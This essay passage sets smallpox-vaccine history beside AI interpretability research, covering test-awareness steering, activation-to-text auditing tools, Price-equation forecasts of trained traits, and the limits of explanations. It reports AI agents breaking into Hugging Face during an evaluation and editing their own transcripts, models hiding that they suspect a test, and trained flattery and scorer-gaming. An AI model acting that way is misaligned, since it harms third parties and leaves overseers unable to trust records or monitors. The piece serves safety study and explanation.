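When WHO declared smallpox eradicated, scientists could explain in outline why one virus protects people against another. *A tale of queens and cows*, a short account from the La Jolla Institute for Immunology (LJI), calls this cross-reactivity. The cowpox and smallpox viruses are similar enough that immune cells that have been exposed to one can recognise the other. LJI scientists found something similar during the COVID-19 pandemic, when some people who had caught common-cold coronaviruses had immune cells that responded to the new virus in the laboratory, although this does not show that those people were protected.

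Scientists knew less about which part of the immune response prevents smallpox. Children who could not make antibodies usually recovered normally from vaccination, but in children whose T cells (another part of the immune system) did not work, the vaccine virus could spread until it killed them. This suggested that T cells were essential. But among people who lived with smallpox patients, those with more antibodies against the virus were less likely to fall ill. The antibodies might have protected them, or might only have been a sign of a good immune response overall.

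Because smallpox has been eradicated, no one can test in people which part of the immune response makes vaccination work. In 2005 researchers vaccinated monkeys, removed different parts of their immune response and exposed them to monkeypox. Monkeys that could not make antibodies lost their protection, but those without the T cells that kill infected cells did not. This is good evidence that antibodies are essential to the vaccine's protection, although monkeypox in monkeys may differ from smallpox in people.

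The identity of the vaccine virus was also a surprise. In 1939 the British bacteriologist Allan Downie showed that it differed from the cowpox virus then infecting cattle. In 2017 researchers reported the genome of a virus from an American vaccine made in 1902. The central part of the genome was about 99.7% similar to that of horsepox virus. Jenner, who thought cowpox came from horses, may have been closer to the truth than his critics supposed. But nineteenth-century producers took material from both cows and horses, so we cannot tell from a 1902 vaccine what Jenner used in 1796.

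A later vaccine shows how this knowledge helps when nobody can test the outcome directly. The traditional vaccine killed roughly one in a million people vaccinated for the first time, which became hard to justify once smallpox was gone. Starting in the 1950s, the German virologist Anton Mayr had passed the vaccine virus through chicken cells more than 500 times, until it could hardly multiply in human cells. The US Food and Drug Administration approved a vaccine made from this strain in 2019, based on animal experiments and antibody levels similar to those from the older vaccine. Regulators used antibodies as a substitute for the outcome, as they had once used extra heartbeats for the heart drugs, but this time they had much better reasons to think the substitute was linked to the outcome. When mpox (formerly called monkeypox) spread widely in 2022, studies found that the vaccine did reduce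 cases.

### Looking inside a model before release

Vaccination is a fairly clear precedent for people's ignorance of how AI works, which Amodei has called "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Nobody had built the virus, though, the way developers build a model. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers have not needed to understand AI systems to make them capable. They expect understanding to help people control and monitor these systems.

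So far interpretability has been most directly useful for studying evaluation awareness. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic noticed that the model often said it seemed to be in a test. Its researchers wanted to know how the model would behave if it did not think so. They used steering, which changes the numbers inside a network while it is running. To steer a model, researchers collect prompts that resemble tests and similar prompts that do not, and record the network's internal activity on each. They then calculate:

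test direction = average activity on test-like prompts − average activity on ordinary prompts

Subtracting some multiple of this direction while the model writes its answer makes the model less likely to treat the situation as a test. When Anthropic suppressed such signals in Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some evaluations, so its ordinary scores had made it look somewhat safer than it was. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, begins his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with this work, as a case that influenced his views on how to do interpretability.

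Researchers can use steering to answer a question that they can't answer by repeating the same test, but the steering may fail. Barez and colleagues report that directions taken from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks. When a direction stops working, there is no error message, and the model carries on as before. So if a steered model behaves well, researchers have to check that the steering changed what the model believed.

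Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, Anthropic used a newer tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how it works. The researchers train two copies of the model together. The first copy receives a list of numbers from inside the original network and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone, which is harder if the description leaves out important information. The copies score better when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

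During the audit, the tool revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not mention this in its written reasoning, so a developer who read only that reasoning would have missed them. The tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, even when they could not see the model's training data. But Barez and colleagues cite another study in which activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about internal activity, gave investigating agents no clear advantage. The benefit seems to depend on the tool and the problem used to test it.

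Anthropic released both Claude models. In these audits, interpretability changed how the company understood its test results, but there is no public sign that it determined whether the models could be released. It was still useful, because a developer who knows that a score is inflated can look for better evidence.

Other investigations have not used these methods. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and METR found successful small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry (2026) searched the published reports for a personal blog post, *Unread,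 Not Unreadable*, and found no sign that anyone had examined the main model's internals. METR could not run the model afterwards.

Henry sees this as a reason to study models' internals, since the investigators depended on records the agents had been trying to edit. It is also a reason to use simpler safeguards properly. OpenAI says its existing monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor was not running.

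### Anthropic's change of priorities

Incidents like these helped persuade Anthropic's interpretability team to prioritize safety work that can produce results within 18 months over a complete account of networks. In the December 2026 update announcing the change, Lindsey explains that investigators increasingly want to know what a model was "thinking" when it broke into a system or tried to cover up something it was not allowed to do. Interpretability researchers can help answer that without explaining everything else the model does.

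The other main reason is the decline in visible reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A team that spent the next ten years on a complete theory would have nothing to offer developers who are losing this source of evidence now.

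Lindsey also reports progress in translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on deployed models, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence. By this account, they still fall short of Anthropic's goal for 2027.

The history of smallpox vaccine partly supports the team's decision. Copeman cleaned the vaccine and Collier dried it with tools that measured one thing well, decades before anyone knew which immune response mattered. But both men could check directly whether the vaccine still worked. People who want an explanation before developers build a superintelligence worry about cases where no such check is possible. The new tools do not answer that worry, because they may help a developer catch a current model that is hiding something without giving any assurance about a much more capable one.

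### Predicting training without tracing the network

Another kind of theory describes how training changes a model's behaviour without describing the model's internal computations. Bernoulli's calculation for inoculation was similar, because it needed only rates. The AI version borrows from evolutionary biology, where biologists can calculate how a trait will spread if they know how strongly it correlates with having more offspring, without knowing which genes produce it.

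As reinforcement learning makes a model's higher-scoring attempts more likely, any trait that tends to appear in those attempts can spread too, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. The Price equation, which the American scientist George Price published in 1970, measures this effect. If each attempt keeps its traits and changes only in how often the model produces it, the equation is:

change in a trait's average level = covariance between the trait and relative growth

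Relative growth is how common an attempt is after an update, divided by how common it was before. Suppose 40% of a model's answers flatter the user, and one round of training makes those answers 10% more common. The covariance is (0.40 × 1.10) − 0.40 = 0.04, so flattery rises from 40% to 44%. This can happen even if the scoring rule doesn't measure flattery, as long as the flattering answers tended to score well for some other reason.

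*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) first tested this on a simple system that chooses from a fixed list of actions, where every quantity can be calculated exactly. The score depended on an action's quality and not on the trait, but the researchers varied how closely the trait was associated with quality. The trait became more common when it went with good actions and less common when it went with bad ones, as the equation implies. They then used the same method to follow traits in small language models.

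The Price equation is true by definition, so it has to match the result once researchers know exactly how much each attempt grew, which makes a match less impressive than it sounds. To forecast a change, they have to assume that the connection between the trait and the score will stay much the same during training.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt at a real forecast. Its researchers measured how common each behaviour was after fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. This was a useful guide to how the finished model would behave, but some behaviours became far more or less common during reinforcement learning. The forecasts improved when the researchers also took into account how much the scoring favoured each behaviour:

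push towards a behaviour in each batch = constant × share of attempts showing it × average advantage

The advantage is how far an attempt scores above its group's average, measured in standard deviations. Leaving out the constant, a behaviour that appears in 2% of attempts with an advantage of 1.5 gets a push of 0.03, while one that appears in 60% with an advantage of 0.1 gets 0.06. A common habit that helps slightly can therefore get a stronger push at first than a rare trick that helps a lot. The researchers compared predicted and actual gains across 318 training runs.

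In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues proposed a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) explains that it separates and measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several reinforcement learning setups. One prediction is that if developers train a model on a wider variety of tasks with the same total computing power, the model will get less practice at each task, so training will favour strategies that work on many of them, such as trying to work out what the scorer will reward.

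That would be a valuable warning, because developers often add variety hoping to improve general behaviour. The warning also concerns a cause they can change, since they choose the tasks and the scoring. The nearest earlier example is the inoculation adapter, which researchers designed from the theory that inoculation reduces the pressure to learn a behaviour. Like Pasteur's weakened microbes, the adapter was something new that people worked out how to make from a partial explanation.

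Someone still has to define and measure a trait before the framework can help to predict it. If a model does not show a behaviour when it detects a test, the measured share will be too low, and so will the forecast. The theory also cannot predict what a model will do in kinds of situations that were absent from both the training and the measurements. Researchers may still have to examine the network's internals in such cases.

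### Explanations that looked complete

Looking inside can lead researchers to trust an explanation too much. Once germ theory was accepted, researchers looked for a microbe that caused smallpox. In 1892 the Italian pathologist Giuseppe Guarnieri saw small round bodies inside infected cells and took them for single-celled parasites responsible for the disease. In the early 1900s a group at Harvard described what it believed was the parasite's life cycle. The bodies were real, and doctors later used them to help diagnose smallpox, but they are places where the virus multiplies rather than parasites.

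The neural networks trained on group operations, which three teams explained in turn, are a useful modern case because the task is simple. In one version, the network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to give the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Five objects can be arranged in 120 ways, so there are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible questions, and researchers can check every answer.

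As Barez and colleagues recount, Chughtai and colleagues first proposed that the networks use representation theory. This branch of mathematics turns each rearrangement into a grid of numbers, so that combining two rearrangements becomes multiplying two grids. Stander and colleagues thought instead that the networks sort the rearrangements into overlapping families, called cosets, and find the answer by working out which families contain it. Wu and colleagues then proposed a broader explanation that covered what each had got right.

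The third team also tried to measure how good its explanation was by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without running the network on every question. This test is demanding because a vague or partly wrong explanation will not support a proof. The team could prove an accuracy of at least 95%, in less time than checking all the answers would take, for only 45% of the networks it trained. The two earlier explanations were not enough to prove any useful minimum.

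In this task, complete outcome evidence was available from the start, and the difficult part was explaining it. Getting the evidence and explaining it are both harder with a frontier model, because nobody can run every possible input or check a proposed explanation against a full set of answers.

Barez and colleagues describe several ways a careful analysis of a large model could mislead. A safety team might examine the 1,000 internal features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour and find nothing wrong, while a feature with a harmless-looking label contributes to deception. Researchers might remove the part of a network that produces a bad behaviour, but a backup route could then produce it instead. Researchers also often study a simpler stand-in network that reproduces the original's activity. The stand-in may reach the same results by a different route, so finding no deception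 in it does not show that the original has none.

If developers use interpretability to decide what to train away, a capable model might also learn to make its computations harder to read. The tools could then appear to show that a problem was gone when training had only hidden it. This would be the internal equivalent of a model learning to recognise tests.

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much of a model they examined and with which tools, and claim no more than that evidence supports. For example, a team could write that it found no deception circuit among the parts that scored in the top 10% for influence on the answer, rather than that the model has none. The narrower claim would be more useful to a regulator, who would still not know how much of the model's behaviour the other parts control. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that has examined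 30% of a model's computations, but they have to ask the reader to assume that such a percentage can be measured.
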